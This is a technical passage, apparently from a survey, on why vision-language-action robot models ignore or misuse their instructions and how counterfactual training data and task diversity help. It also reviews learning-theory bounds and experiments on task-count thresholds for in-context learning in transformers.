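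These comparisons show what the data permit, but they don't show that the normal model ignored its instructions. On the Goal suite, it clearly used them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested this more directly by giving five trained VLAs empty or wrong instructions. The models tolerated this at least twice as well on LIBERO's Object suite, where the scene identifies the task, as on the Goal suite. When Physical Intelligence's π0.5 was given the words "do not" followed by the task, it still completed the task in 29 of 30 runs.

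### An instruction as the key to a stored movement

Suppose a robot trains with a mug on its left and a sponge on its right, and receives equally many requests for each. H(ℓ | v) is one bit, so a robot that ignores the instruction will be wrong half the time. But it can learn that "mug" means "reach left". If someone then swaps the objects and asks for the mug, the robot will reach left and bring the sponge, even though it has carried out the same request many times before.

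*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes this as an instruction-keyed lookup and contrasts it with a grounded policy. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), locates it in the current scene s, and acts on the result:

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

A lookup policy compares the instruction with the training instructions ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and so on, and finds the nearest one:

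π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j))

Here f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and d is a distance between lists. The policy then produces the family of movements that went with the nearest training instruction. By design, it can only respond to an instruction for a new goal with the movements for an old one.

Both policies fit the training data if each instruction always goes with one narrow family of movements. The models in that study learn by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a movement through a series of small corrections. The best correction is the average of the demonstrated ones, given the noisy movement, the scene and the instruction. If the instruction alone nearly determines the movement, this average is nearly the same when the key k(ℓ) replaces the scene and the instruction. More demonstrations of the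 same kind improve the estimate of the average, but both policies still fit the data.

The pure lookup is an idealization, since the arm in that study still followed a wrongly chosen object by sight.

The mug and sponge example is enough to work out which demonstrations rule out which policy. In layout 1, the mug is on the left and the sponge is on the right. In layout 2, their positions are swapped.

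| Demonstrations | Policy using only the scene | Policy using only the instruction | Grounded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in layout 1, sponge in layout 2 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Mug and sponge in layout 1 | Ruled out | Fits | Fits |
| Mug in layouts 1 and 2 | Fits | Ruled out | Fits |
| Mug in layouts 1 and 2, sponge in layout 1 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Fits |

Two demonstrations can rule out only one of the two shortcuts, depending on whether the scene or the instruction stays fixed. Even the three demonstrations in the last row don't guarantee a grounded policy, because a network could memorize the three pairs separately and do anything when asked for the sponge in layout 2.

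Both shortcuts occur in practice. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested six vision-language-action models on scenes from LIBERO's Object suite, but requested a different object than the scene's original task had. Three models still went where the original task had sent them. The other three, π0.5 and two relatives, mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, as if looking up a stored location.

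A single network can contain both a lookup, which connects the instruction directly to the action, and a grounded mechanism, which works through the image. When the experimenters moved the requested object, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 episodes. That number rose to 64 when they blocked the direct connection, and fell to zero when they blocked the route through the image instead. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct connection, so it had learned a lookup that it hardly needed there.

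An agent can learn to respond to a single word in its instruction with a fixed movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined positions (top or bottom) with colours (red or blue) in a coffee-making task. GR00T-N1.6, a robot model from Nvidia, always picked the intended object when the instruction named a position, but did so only 5% of the time when it named a colour. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was following a consistent wrong rule. The word "red" made it move down, wherever the red object was.

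### New instructions for familiar scenes

One way to make an agent use its instructions is to add *counterfactual instructions*, which are feasible in a familiar scene but require a different action from the one trained there. Nobody has demonstrated that different action, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates it. For a wheeled robot, the method cuts each recorded route into simple segments such as "turn left" or "go forward". At the boundaries between segments, a vision and language model is given the camera image and proposes something else the robot could have done, such as turning right at an orange table, and the simple command that would begin it. A small policy, trained only to follow simple commands, then produces the next eight steps. *CAST* adds the new instruction and steps to the dataset as an alternative ending to the recorded route.

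The mutual information between action and instruction at a given view, I(a; ℓ | v), is at least H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v), where c is the simple command. The first term grows with the variety of commands at each view, and the second is zero if every instruction implies one command. If a view has four equally common commands, each with its own instructions, the mutual information there is at least two bits. Glossop and colleagues offer this as a conceptual model and acknowledge that their method satisfies it only approximately.

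They tested the robot on 27 instructions in three real environments, with five trials each. It succeeded 27 percentage points more often than an otherwise identical model trained without the counterfactual data. The added examples also made the dataset larger, so this comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity. Their robot-arm experiment is more informative on that point. With distracting objects on the table, the standard model often wavered between two plausible actions, and the counterfactual data doubled the success rate. Without distractors, the two models did about equally well, though a general benefit from more data should have appeared there too.

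Human judges rated about 70% of the added counterfactual labels correct, and many of the incorrect ones would probably have led to a collision. The robot still learned to follow instructions better and kept its ability to avoid obstacles.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot on new instructions by reusing actions from other demonstrations. Suppose a robot has put yellow cubes on yellow plates and green cubes on green plates, and the new instruction asks for a yellow cube on a green plate. There is a demonstration of placing a cube on the green plate, but it comes from a different scene, so its exact movements may not work here. The method therefore splits the network's internal summary into one part for the required skill and another for the visible state. It combines the skill part from the new instruction with the state part from the green-plate demonstration,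 and trains the network to reproduce that demonstration's action from the two. The network thus learns to link the new instruction to the right skill without a demonstration of that instruction.

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. Their model learns to predict actions both from the image alone and from the image with the instruction. An extra term in the objective rewards internal action representations from which the instruction is easier to recover than from the image alone. This raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, and from 55.2% to 66.5% in the unfamiliar simulated environment. The method depends on some ambiguity in the data or in how the model interprets it, because if every scene had exactly one instruction, the action could add no information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. Lian and colleagues regard collecting ambiguous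 scenes as the long-term solution.

Their experiment with coloured blocks suggests that training on ambiguous scenes isn't enough to make an agent reliably pursue a new goal. They trained a real robot arm on 100 demonstrations each for green, blue and yellow blocks, with several colours in view at once. The standard model then picked up a single block of a trained colour in 21 of 30 trials, but the held-out red block in only 2 of 30. With the new objective, these counts rose to 25 and 9. The counts don't show whether the arm went for another colour in the failed red-block trials or tried for the red block and missed.

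### New scenes for familiar instructions

To rule out a lookup from instruction to action, the instruction has to stay fixed while the scene and the correct action change. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* proposes a training method that does this with pairs of examples, called Equivariant Counterfactual Training. The two examples in each pair have the same instruction, but the robot can tell their scenes apart, and a different action succeeds in each. For LIBERO, a program mirrors or shifts a demonstrated scene, transforms the arm's path to match, replays it in simulation and keeps the runs that succeed. Training then uses both examples in a pair in the same update.

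The main test swapped the positions of objects and left the instruction unchanged. Averaged over the four suites, π0.5's success rose from 36% with standard training to 59% with the full method, while its success in the original scenes stayed above 92% in every suite. The number of training steps and the batch size were the same, and each figure averages three training runs. Adding the new scenes without pairing them gave 56%, so most of the gain came from the new scenes. None of the swapped test layouts closely matched an added training layout.

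The swap test keeps the request and changes the scene. When the test changed the request instead, average success rose only from 21% to 28%. The mug-and-sponge table suggests this is because mirroring a scene with only one task produces another scene with only one task, so a policy that uses only the scene can still fit the training data.

In an experiment with a real robot arm, each model learned to put four objects in a box from 400 demonstrations. The standard model had 100 demonstrations for each object in one layout, and the others had 25 for each object in each of four layouts.

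| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Positions absent from training | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| Two cans swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

The one-layout robot had never practised reaching for other positions, so its score of 3 out of 40 could partly reflect a lack of skill. The swap test result is harder to explain by a lack of skill, because the robot already knew how to reach both places. For this test, the experimenters retrained the four-layout models without the layout that matched the swap.

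Adding more demonstrations of the original kind helped much less. When the experimenters trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations, success on swapped positions and changed requests stayed at least 34 percentage points below success in the original scenes. On the Object suite, success after a swap fell from about 40% to 24% as the data quadrupled. These were single training runs with a fixed number of steps, so the fall may be noise, but the gap showed no sign of closing. Further reinforcement learning on the original tasks didn't close it either.

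Some datasets already contain the necessary variety. CALVIN, another simulation benchmark, includes demonstrations of the same instructions in rooms whose drawers and switches are in different places. Pairing those demonstrations during training raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, with no new data. Each figure comes from one training run.

### What an added example has to contain

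An added example must require a different action, and the robot must be able to tell from its inputs which action is right. An early attempt at the mirrored scenes did not meet the second requirement. The experimenters mirrored the Object suite's scenes from front to back, which reversed part of the required movement but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the camera image. The same instruction now required different movements in different scenes, and the robot had no visible cue for choosing between them. Its success rate in the original scenes fell from 94% to 24%.

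Mirroring from left to right kept success in the original scenes at 93%. A sideways or diagonal shift isn't always necessary, but adding one to the front-to-back mirror restored success to 97%. Clear visual differences still weren't enough to make the robot handle swapped objects. When it was trained on the Object suite alone, every version that still performed well in the original scenes succeeded less than 8% of the time after a swap. Success after a swap reached 71% only in the main experiment, which used all four suites and a different fine-tuning method.

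The examples also have to vary the part of the instruction that later requests will change. After training with the added scenes, π0.5 was much better at following new destinations in the Spatial suite. It wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 runs, compared with 29 of 30 for the original model. But when the instruction named a different object, it still usually picked up the bowl. Every training instruction in that suite had named the same black bowl, so even with the added scenes, the robot could complete the training tasks without using the object's name.

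## What learning theory says about the number and spread of training tasks

Learning theory has a single number for measuring gaps in training like the one the black bowl left. The number is zero when the training tasks leave out something a new task needs, and it grows as they more evenly cover what new tasks need. Most of the theory concerns learners that predict answers, but some of it extends to agents that act.

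### A shared representation and a new task

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider a learner with t training tasks and n samples of each. A sample is an input x with a noisy answer. All tasks share a function h, the representation, which turns x into a list of r features. Each task j also has its own function f_j, which turns those features into an answer. The learner fits h and every f_j together to the nt training samples. It then receives m samples of a new task, keeps the learned h, and fits only a new function f_0.

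Their bound limits the learner's extra loss on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor. Up to constants and logarithms, this loss is at most

(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t·C(F)) / (nt)] + √[C(F) / m]

C(H) is the complexity of the set of functions from which the learner chooses h, and C(F) is the corresponding complexity for the task functions. For many kinds of function, complexity grows with the number of adjustable parameters. The diversity constant ν measures how well the training tasks cover the features.

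The fraction under the first root equals C(H)/(nt) + C(F)/n. All nt samples help the learner find h, so C(H) is divided by nt. But only n samples help it find each task's own function, so C(F)/n stays the same however many tasks there are. The number of new samples, m, affects only the error from fitting f_0, which more training data does not reduce. A small ν magnifies all the error left over from training. Learning the new task from scratch would give a loss of about √[(C(H) + C(F))/m], which is much worse if h is complex and m is small.

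An earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues (2016) falls as t and m grow but not as n grows, so more samples of the same tasks would not lower it. That rate is the best possible within its framework. Tripuraneni and colleagues obtain a better rate by assuming that the training tasks are diverse and that inputs have the same distribution in every task.

To define diversity, take any representation h′ that the learner might adopt instead of the true h. Let L_train(h′) be the average extra loss on the training tasks when the learner uses h′ with the best possible f for each task. Let L_new(h′) be the extra loss on the worst new task, again with the best possible f. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′,

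L_new(h′) ≤ L_train(h′)/ν + ε

This is the formal version of task diversity, and it limits how much worse a representation can do on a new task than in training. Suppose ε is 0 and the learner's representation adds 0.01 to its error in training. On a new task, the representation adds at most 0.02 if ν is 1/2, but could add as much as 1 if ν is 0.01.

### A worked example with two features

In the linear case, the answer to task j is the dot product α_j · h(x), where α_j is a list of r weights. Diversity then depends on the direction in feature space that the tasks cover least. Each direction u of length 1 has an average value of (α_j · u)² over the training tasks, and ν is the smallest of these averages, up to a constant factor. With fewer than r tasks, some direction is perpendicular to every α_j, so ν is zero.

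For two features, h₁ and h₂, the smallest average comes out as follows.

| Training tasks | ν |
|---|---|
| 100 with weights (1, 0) | 0 |
| 99 with weights (1, 0), one with (0, 1) | 0.01 |
| 50 with weights (1, 0.1), 50 with (1, −0.1) | 0.01 |
| One with weights (1, 0), one with (0, 1) | 0.5 |

Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the loss is squared error, and the learner gets h₁ right but replaces h₂ with something irrelevant. On the 100 tasks with weights (1, 0), this mistake adds nothing to the loss, so no amount of data would correct it. On the tasks with weights (1, ±0.1), it adds only 0.1² = 0.01, which is easily lost in the noise. On a new task with weights (0, 1), it adds 1. On the pair of tasks in the last row, the average training loss is 1/2, which is large enough to make the mistake easy to detect.

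The second row has the same ν as the near-copies for a different reason. One of its tasks depends entirely on h₂, but that task makes up only 1% of the average. The levels with the cheese away from the corner also counted for little in the average when they were rare.

For yes-or-no answers and inputs of d numbers, Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the loss by about

(1/ν) × (√[dr²/(nt)] + √[r/n]) + √[r/m]

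With d = 100 and n = 10,000, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of the bound that comes from training is about 0.31 for the two tasks in the last row and 3.4 for the 100 near-copies. It is 11 times worse for the near-copies even though they supply 50 times as much data. If training makes that part negligible, the number of new samples the learner needs is proportional to r instead of d, which is 50 times fewer here.

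Even perfectly spread tasks cover each feature less well when there are more features. If no list of weights has length greater than 1, the averages over r perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the smallest average, ν, is at most 1/r. With ten features, ν can't exceed 0.1, however many tasks there are.

### When the task functions are not linear

Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, ask what happens when the task functions bend. They call training tasks *transferable* to a particular new task if a bound like the one above holds for it, and diverse if the bound holds for every new task in a class. Tasks with weights (1, 0) are transferable to a task with weights (0.5, 0), for example, although they are not diverse. (Xu and Tewari's constant corresponds to 1/ν, so a smaller one is better.)

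In the worst case, the task functions form a finite list and have nothing in common. Training then prepares the agent only for the tasks it includes, so diversity requires training on the whole list. This was the case for the robot that learned eight arbitrary sounds for eight objects.

Neural networks with a single bend can be nearly as bad. An example is a task function of the form max(0, w · z − 0.9), where z is the list of features, w is a list of weights, and neither is longer than 1. This function outputs zero unless z points almost the same way as w. With two features, the possible directions of z form a circle and each task responds to an arc of about 52 degrees, so covering the circle takes at least seven tasks. With fewer, the learner can represent the inputs in the gaps wrongly without any training loss, and a new task that responds to those inputs will expose the error. Two tasks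 are enough for linear functions, which respond to every direction except those perpendicular to their weights.

The gap between the two cases widens quickly as features are added. Xu and Tewari prove that with r features, the number of tasks needed for diversity is at least of the order of 2^r. That is about 1,000 tasks for ten features, compared with 10 linear tasks, and about a billion for 30 features, compared with 30 linear tasks. With fewer tasks, some representation has zero training loss but a loss on some new task equal to an eighth of the largest squared output. The theorem shows that the training data can't rule out this representation, but not that a trained network would learn it.

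For general task functions, Xu and Tewari relate the requirement to the *eluder dimension*. Their version is the length of the shortest list of tasks for which any two representations with nearly the same outputs on the list must also have nearly the same outputs on every other task. Until the number of training tasks t reaches this length, the loss on some new task can be at least t/2 times the average training loss. The guarantee therefore worsens in proportion to t, as if the tasks had nothing in common.

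Nonlinear functions don't always require so many tasks. If every task function is within a small error of a weighted sum of k known functions, k suitable tasks are enough, apart from that error. Tripuraneni and colleagues also consider new tasks that are averages of the training tasks. In their example, which has a single feature and increasing task functions that may be curved, ν is at least 1/t. The factor of t covers the case where all the training error falls on one task and the new task is a copy of it.

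It also helps if the training tasks are simpler than the new one. Xu and Tewari show that a representation learned from diverse linear tasks can support a new task that needs a deeper network on top, given enough samples to train that network. In their simulations, as they divided a fixed total of 4,000 training answers among more outputs, prediction error on the new task fell and varied less across 100 runs. But when nonlinear layers separated the representation from the training outputs, pretraining did not help significantly, and with two or three such layers it did some harm.

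### Shared features in reinforcement learning

An early result for agents avoids the question of coverage by assuming that new tasks repeat earlier ones. In Brunskill and Li (2013), *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, each task is drawn at random from a finite set of environments, and the agent isn't told which one it has. It learns the set from its first tasks and then needs only enough experience in each later task to recognize the environment. If there are four environments and the rarest is drawn 5% of the time, the first 86 tasks will include all four with at least 95% probability.

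Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, allow the new environment to differ from all the training environments. In environment j, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is φ(s, a) · μ_j(s′). All environments share the r features in φ, but each has its own μ_j. The agent explores t training environments and fits φ and every μ_j together.

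Learning the environments together requires less experience in each than learning them separately once the number of environments, t, exceeds some multiple of K/r⁵, where K is the number of actions and r is the number of features. With 1,000 actions and two features, K/r⁵ is about 31. Passing this threshold doesn't mean the agent is ready for a new environment. Part of the experience needed in each environment doesn't shrink as t grows, because the agent still has to explore each one sufficiently.

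To extend the result to a new environment, Cheng and colleagues assume that its transition probabilities are within a distance ξ of a weighted sum of those in the training environments. They also assume that every state is reachable in training. Given N recorded samples with good coverage of the new environment, the agent's loss of return is then at most about

H√r × ξ_down + H × max(r, √p) / √N

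H is the number of steps in an episode, and p measures the complexity of the reward. ξ_down is ξ plus a term proportional to t times the average error of the learned training models. New samples reduce only the term containing √N. If the new environment lies outside the span of the old ones, ξ is large and the bound allows a loss that more samples cannot remove.

### Diverse tasks as a way to explore

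An agent's training tasks also affect which states it visits. A common exploration method, ε-greedy, follows the current best policy but takes a random action with a small probability. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this simple method can be efficient if the agent has a diverse set of tasks and explores each one with the policies it has learned for the others.

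In their example, an agent can move forward or backward in a hallway. If the only goal is 20 steps away and an episode lasts 20 steps, an agent that moves at random will reach the goal about once in a million episodes. Now suppose the agent has already mastered 19 other tasks, with goals at every distance from 1 to 19. To explore the 20th task, it picks one of its 20 policies at random, and at step h it takes a random action with probability 1/(h + 1).

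The agent picks the policy for distance 19 with probability 1/20. That policy completes its 19 steps without a random action with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × 19/20 = 1/20. The agent then takes a random action with probability 1/21, and that action moves it forward half the time. The product is one success in 16,800 episodes, even ignoring other routes to the goal. The same argument applies to each earlier goal, so the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the length of the hallway.

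Xu and colleagues generalize this into a second definition of diversity. Whenever the agent's policy for at least one task falls short of the best by β or more, the agent must be able to use its current exploration to learn about a better policy for some task. With a finite number of states, this means that neither the better policy nor the current one visits any state-action pair more than c times as often as the exploration does. The better policy's improvement over the current one, divided by √c, must stay above a fixed level that depends on β. The resulting guarantee covers only the training tasks, but the definition captures a form of diversity that the spread of task weights doesn't.

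Suppose at some step the agent can go to state 1 or state 2. One task has reward weights (1, 0) for the two states, and the other has (0.51, 0.49). Neither list is a multiple of the other, so the weights have full rank. But the best policy goes to state 1 in both tasks. If a later goal lies beyond state 2, neither policy helps the agent explore the way there.

Changing the second task's weights to (0.49, 0.51) makes its best policy go to state 2. By the earlier linear calculation, this change of 0.02 in each weight raises ν only from about 0.09 to 0.10. The two definitions differ because rewards vary smoothly with the weights, while the best policy switches abruptly.

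Full rank is therefore not enough, but Xu and colleagues give a set of tasks that is sufficient. When the number of states is finite, the set has one task for each combination of state and episode step, and that task rewards the agent only for being in that state at that step. With 100 states and 20 steps, the set has 2,000 tasks, although smaller sets may also work.

They also trained a simulated two-legged walker to cross rows of stumps. Walkers trained on stump heights of 0 to 0.3 mastered an average of 28 out of 121 test courses. Those trained on heights of 1.3 to 1.6 mastered 42, and those trained on heights of 2.6 to 3.0 mastered 12. The three ranges are about equally wide, so the spread of heights can't explain the difference. Policies trained on the middle heights produced more varied internal features, which fits the theory, but the difficulty of those courses may also have been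 better suited to learning.

### Pursuing a goal without samples of it

In a zero-shot test, m is zero, so the term √[C(F)/m] is infinite. The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore gives no guarantee, no matter how diverse the training tasks were.

Suppose a learner has trained on tasks A and B, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and has learned both features perfectly. It must then perform task C, with weights (0.6, 0.8). Two noise-free samples from C would usually be enough to find the weights, because they give two equations for two unknowns, but the task's name alone gives the learner no information about them. If the learner treats C as A, its squared error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, even though its representation has no error. The equivalent mistake for an agent with a goal input is to pursue a familiar goal when given a new one.

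Like the goal encoder in the corridor, the learner gets only one example of how descriptions map to weights from each training task. Because nt counts every sample, it overstates the data available for learning to interpret goals.

One standard argument does cover new goals without samples, if they come at random from the same distribution as the training goals. Suppose training chooses from a fixed set of M policies, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's exact return on each of t training goals is known. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages, then gives the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return on a new goal is below the training average by at most

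√[ln(M/δ) / (2t)]

With a million policies and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a value above 1 for eight goals, so it guarantees nothing. For 1,000 goals it gives about 0.09, and for 10,000 about 0.03. A network has far more than a million possible settings, so it would need far more goals for the same guarantee. Yet the robot that reached points along a line needed only about seven, because position varied smoothly and its network could use that. The argument also applies only to the average over random goals, not to a held-out goal that experimenters chose deliberately or to a new kind of goal.

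Stronger guarantees are possible when the agent receives the new goal as a reward function and doesn't have to interpret a description. Examples include the nearest-goal bound for successor features and a result from Cheng and colleagues, whose agent learns models of its training environments by exploring them without rewards. Given any reward function afterwards, the agent can plan in these models, and the resulting policies are near-optimal on average across the training environments. It can therefore pursue a new goal zero-shot, but only in environments it has already explored. If the goal is a sentence, the agent could misinterpret it and plan just as well for the wrong reward function.

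## Experiments that find a threshold in the number of training tasks

The bounds so far describe what training data can rule out, but not what a trained network will do. To find that out, researchers have trained the same kind of network on larger and larger sets of tasks and looked for the number of tasks at which it begins to handle new ones.

Most of this work builds on one experiment with transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples. Each rule is a list w of D weights. The network reads an input x_1 (a list of D random numbers), then its answer y_1 (w · x_1 plus some noise), then x_2, y_2 and so on, predicting each answer before reading it. The rule stays the same throughout a sequence.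 Before training, the researchers drew M rules from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. They tested the network on new rules from the same distribution.

The network's settings stay fixed during a test, so it can learn about a new rule only from the examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. This isn't zero-shot, because the examples are data from the new task. The network gets up to 16 examples of a rule with eight weights, so if it fails on a new rule, a lack of information is not the main reason.

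### A memorizing estimator and a general one

Suppose the network has read some examples, and let E_i be the sum of squared errors that training rule w_i would have made on them. If the true rule is certain to be one of the M training rules, the best estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = p_1w_1 + ... + p_Mw_M, where p_i = exp(−E_i/2σ²) / [exp(−E_1/2σ²) + ... + exp(−E_M/2σ²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This memorizing estimator achieves the lowest possible training loss. If the true rule could instead be any draw from the Gaussian, the best estimate is ridge regression:

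ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X is one example's input, y lists the answers, and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't use any of the training rules. It fits weights to the examples and shrinks them towards zero when the examples are few or noisy.

For the earlier tasks A, B and C, the training rules are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the new rule is C = (0.6, 0.8), σ² is 0.25, and the noise is zero in this example. The network receives the input (1, 0) with the answer 0.6, and the input (0, 1) with the answer 0.8. Rule A predicts 1 and 0, so its total squared error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Rule B predicts 0 and 1, so its total is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. The exponentials are 0.20 for A and 0.45 for B, which gives A 31% of the weight and B 69%. The last row of the table repeats each example ten times.

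| Examples of C = (0.6, 0.8) | Memorizing estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.69) | (0.48, 0.64) |
| 20 | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.59, 0.78) |

At first the memorizing estimator approximates C with a blend of familiar rules. As evidence about the new task accumulates, the estimator converges on B, the familiar rule nearest to C, and its squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.4. This is the regression counterpart of collapse onto a familiar goal.

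### Between 16,384 and 32,768 rules

Raventós and colleagues mostly used rules with eight weights and a noise variance of 0.25. With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the memorizing estimator. The transformer did almost as well as possible on the training rules and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training rules, its errors smoothly approached those of ridge regression. For new rules halfway between two training rules, a transformer trained on 1,024 rules beat the memorizing estimator, and one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

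A smooth curve has no obvious threshold, so Raventós and colleagues tested the effect of more data. They kept the list of rules fixed, doubled and then quadrupled the number of training sequences, and measured how far the network's predictions were from those of ridge regression. With between 2^10 and 2^14 rules (1,024 to 16,384), more data moved the network's predictions further from ridge regression's. Above a point somewhere between 2^14 and 2^15 (32,768) rules, more data moved them closer. The researchers infer that with unlimited data the smooth curve would become an abrupt change.

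The threshold is therefore the number of training rules at which further training stops reducing a network's ability to handle new ones. Just below it, a network can already be fairly good at new rules and then lose some of that ability as it keeps training on the same list. The networks there had plenty of data, since even the smallest training run included about 7,800 sequences for each of 16,384 rules.

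Unlike in the earlier examples of shortcuts, training here favours the memorizing solution, because the memorizing estimator would achieve the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, the network learns the general solution anyway, and its training loss stays above that minimum.

When the experimenters trained a smaller network for four times as long, its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. This is evidence against the explanation that the network hadn't trained long enough to memorize. It also seems unlikely that the network just remembers its training rules vaguely. The transformer still did better than the memorizing estimator when the experimenters replaced each rule in the estimator with a blurred version, using the amount of blur that worked best on new rules.

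Memory does seem to matter in a related task, in which a network predicts sequences generated by random chains. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the time needed to memorize grew without limit as the number of training chains approached about 7,000. With more than about 256 chains, the network could memorize only some of them.

The threshold also depends on the network. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, so a more capable network needed more rules before it stopped memorizing. Widening the larger transformer did not raise its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

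With 8, 16 and 32 weights per rule, the threshold was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 training rules, so it grew in proportion to the number of weights, at about 2,000 rules per weight. The number of training rules needed to have one close to every possible new rule grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformer was not relying on near neighbours.

### A calculation that gives one rule per dimension

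Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, used a simplified one-layer transformer whose error they could calculate. They let the dimension d, the number of training rules k and the number of examples per sequence grow together, keeping the ratio κ = k/d fixed. With long sequences and plenty of training data, the extra error on new rules, compared with training rules, is proportional to 1 − κ when there are fewer training rules than dimensions (κ < 1) and zero when there are more (κ > 1).

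A set of k random training rules spans only k of the d directions. The factor 1 − κ, or 1 − k/d, is the average fraction of a new random rule's squared length that lies in directions no training rule used. With 50 rules in 100 dimensions and no noise, half the variance in the answers comes from these directions. In the linear theory, the diversity constant ν is zero in this case.

For eight dimensions, this ratio implies that the change should happen at eight rules. But the transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained on 64 rules still failed on new ones. Lu and colleagues set out to explain that experiment, and their model does change from memorizing to generalizing, but at a very different number of rules.

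Part of the reason is that their simplified network predicts by applying a learned matrix to a summary of the examples. It can learn which directions the training rules occupy, but unlike the memorizing estimator, it cannot pick one stored rule out of thousands. They also trained an ordinary nonlinear transformer, and its change came at a ratio slightly below 1. They trained it on 10d² sequences, or 4,000 for d = 20, whereas the earlier experiment used at least 128 million. Since more training on a small set of rules encourages memorizing, the amount of data may explain much of the remaining difference.

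Later analyses also find that training on more tasks improves performance on new ones. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that adapts its features with one whose features are fixed. With more training tasks, both did better on new tasks, but the learner with fixed features became less accurate on the training tasks.

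### When training and test rules come from different distributions

So far the new rules have come from the same distribution as the training rules. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculate what happens when the two distributions differ.

Suppose rules have two weights, and that in training the first varies a lot (variance 1.8) and the second only a little (variance 0.2). A simple measure of mismatch divides each weight's test variance by its training variance and averages the two ratios. If the test rules match the training rules, the result is 1. If only one weight varies in the test, with variance 2, the result is 5 when it is the second weight and 0.56 when it is the first. A test that varies only the weight that varied most in training can therefore be easier than a test on the training distribution.

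Letey and colleagues derive a more exact measure that accounts for noise and for limited numbers of rules and examples. When they varied the test rules given to an ordinary two-layer transformer, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors. The simple measure had a correlation of 0.96.

If the test rules depend mostly on directions that are weak in training, adding more training rules can increase the error, because the new rules come from the same lopsided distribution and don't supply the examples the network lacks. With few training rules, training on the test distribution gave a higher calculated error than concentrating even more heavily on the test's main directions. The difference shrank as the number of rules grew.

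### Varying coverage and number separately

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates how many tasks an agent trains on from how varied they are. Every rule had a length of 1, so the possible rules formed a sphere in ten dimensions. The training rules came from a cap on that sphere, which contains all the rules within an angle φ of a central one. A cap of 180° is the whole sphere. Each training sequence used a new rule, so every network trained on over seven million rules, however narrow its cap.

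Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new rules inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including on rules nearly opposite the centre. For a 120° cap, those rules are at least 55° from any training rule, so a network that used the nearest training rule would have a squared error of at least 0.85, out of a possible 4. Networks trained on caps as narrow as about 45° still did better on the opposite side than they would have by using the nearest training rule.

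A 120° cap covers about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, so this result is less dramatic than it may sound. In three dimensions the cap covers only 75%, yet the change came at about the same angle. The share of rules covered therefore does not set the threshold.

The linear diversity constant, ν, doesn't explain the angle either. A 90° cap is half the sphere, and each rule in it is the opposite of a rule in the other half. Reversing a rule leaves the square of each weight unchanged, so the average squares are the same for the half-sphere as for the whole sphere. ν is therefore already at its maximum at 90°, yet the networks needed a wider cap. Goddard and colleagues have no theory that predicts the angle.

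They then limited the number of rules as well. They combined 12 caps, from 15° to 180°, with 10 list lengths, from 4 to 2,048 rules, and trained four networks for each combination, 480 in all. Counting a loss below 1% of the maximum as success, they found three regimes:

| Training rules | New rules inside the cap | New rules opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Failure | Failure |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Success | Failure |
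| Many, from a wide cap | Success | Success |

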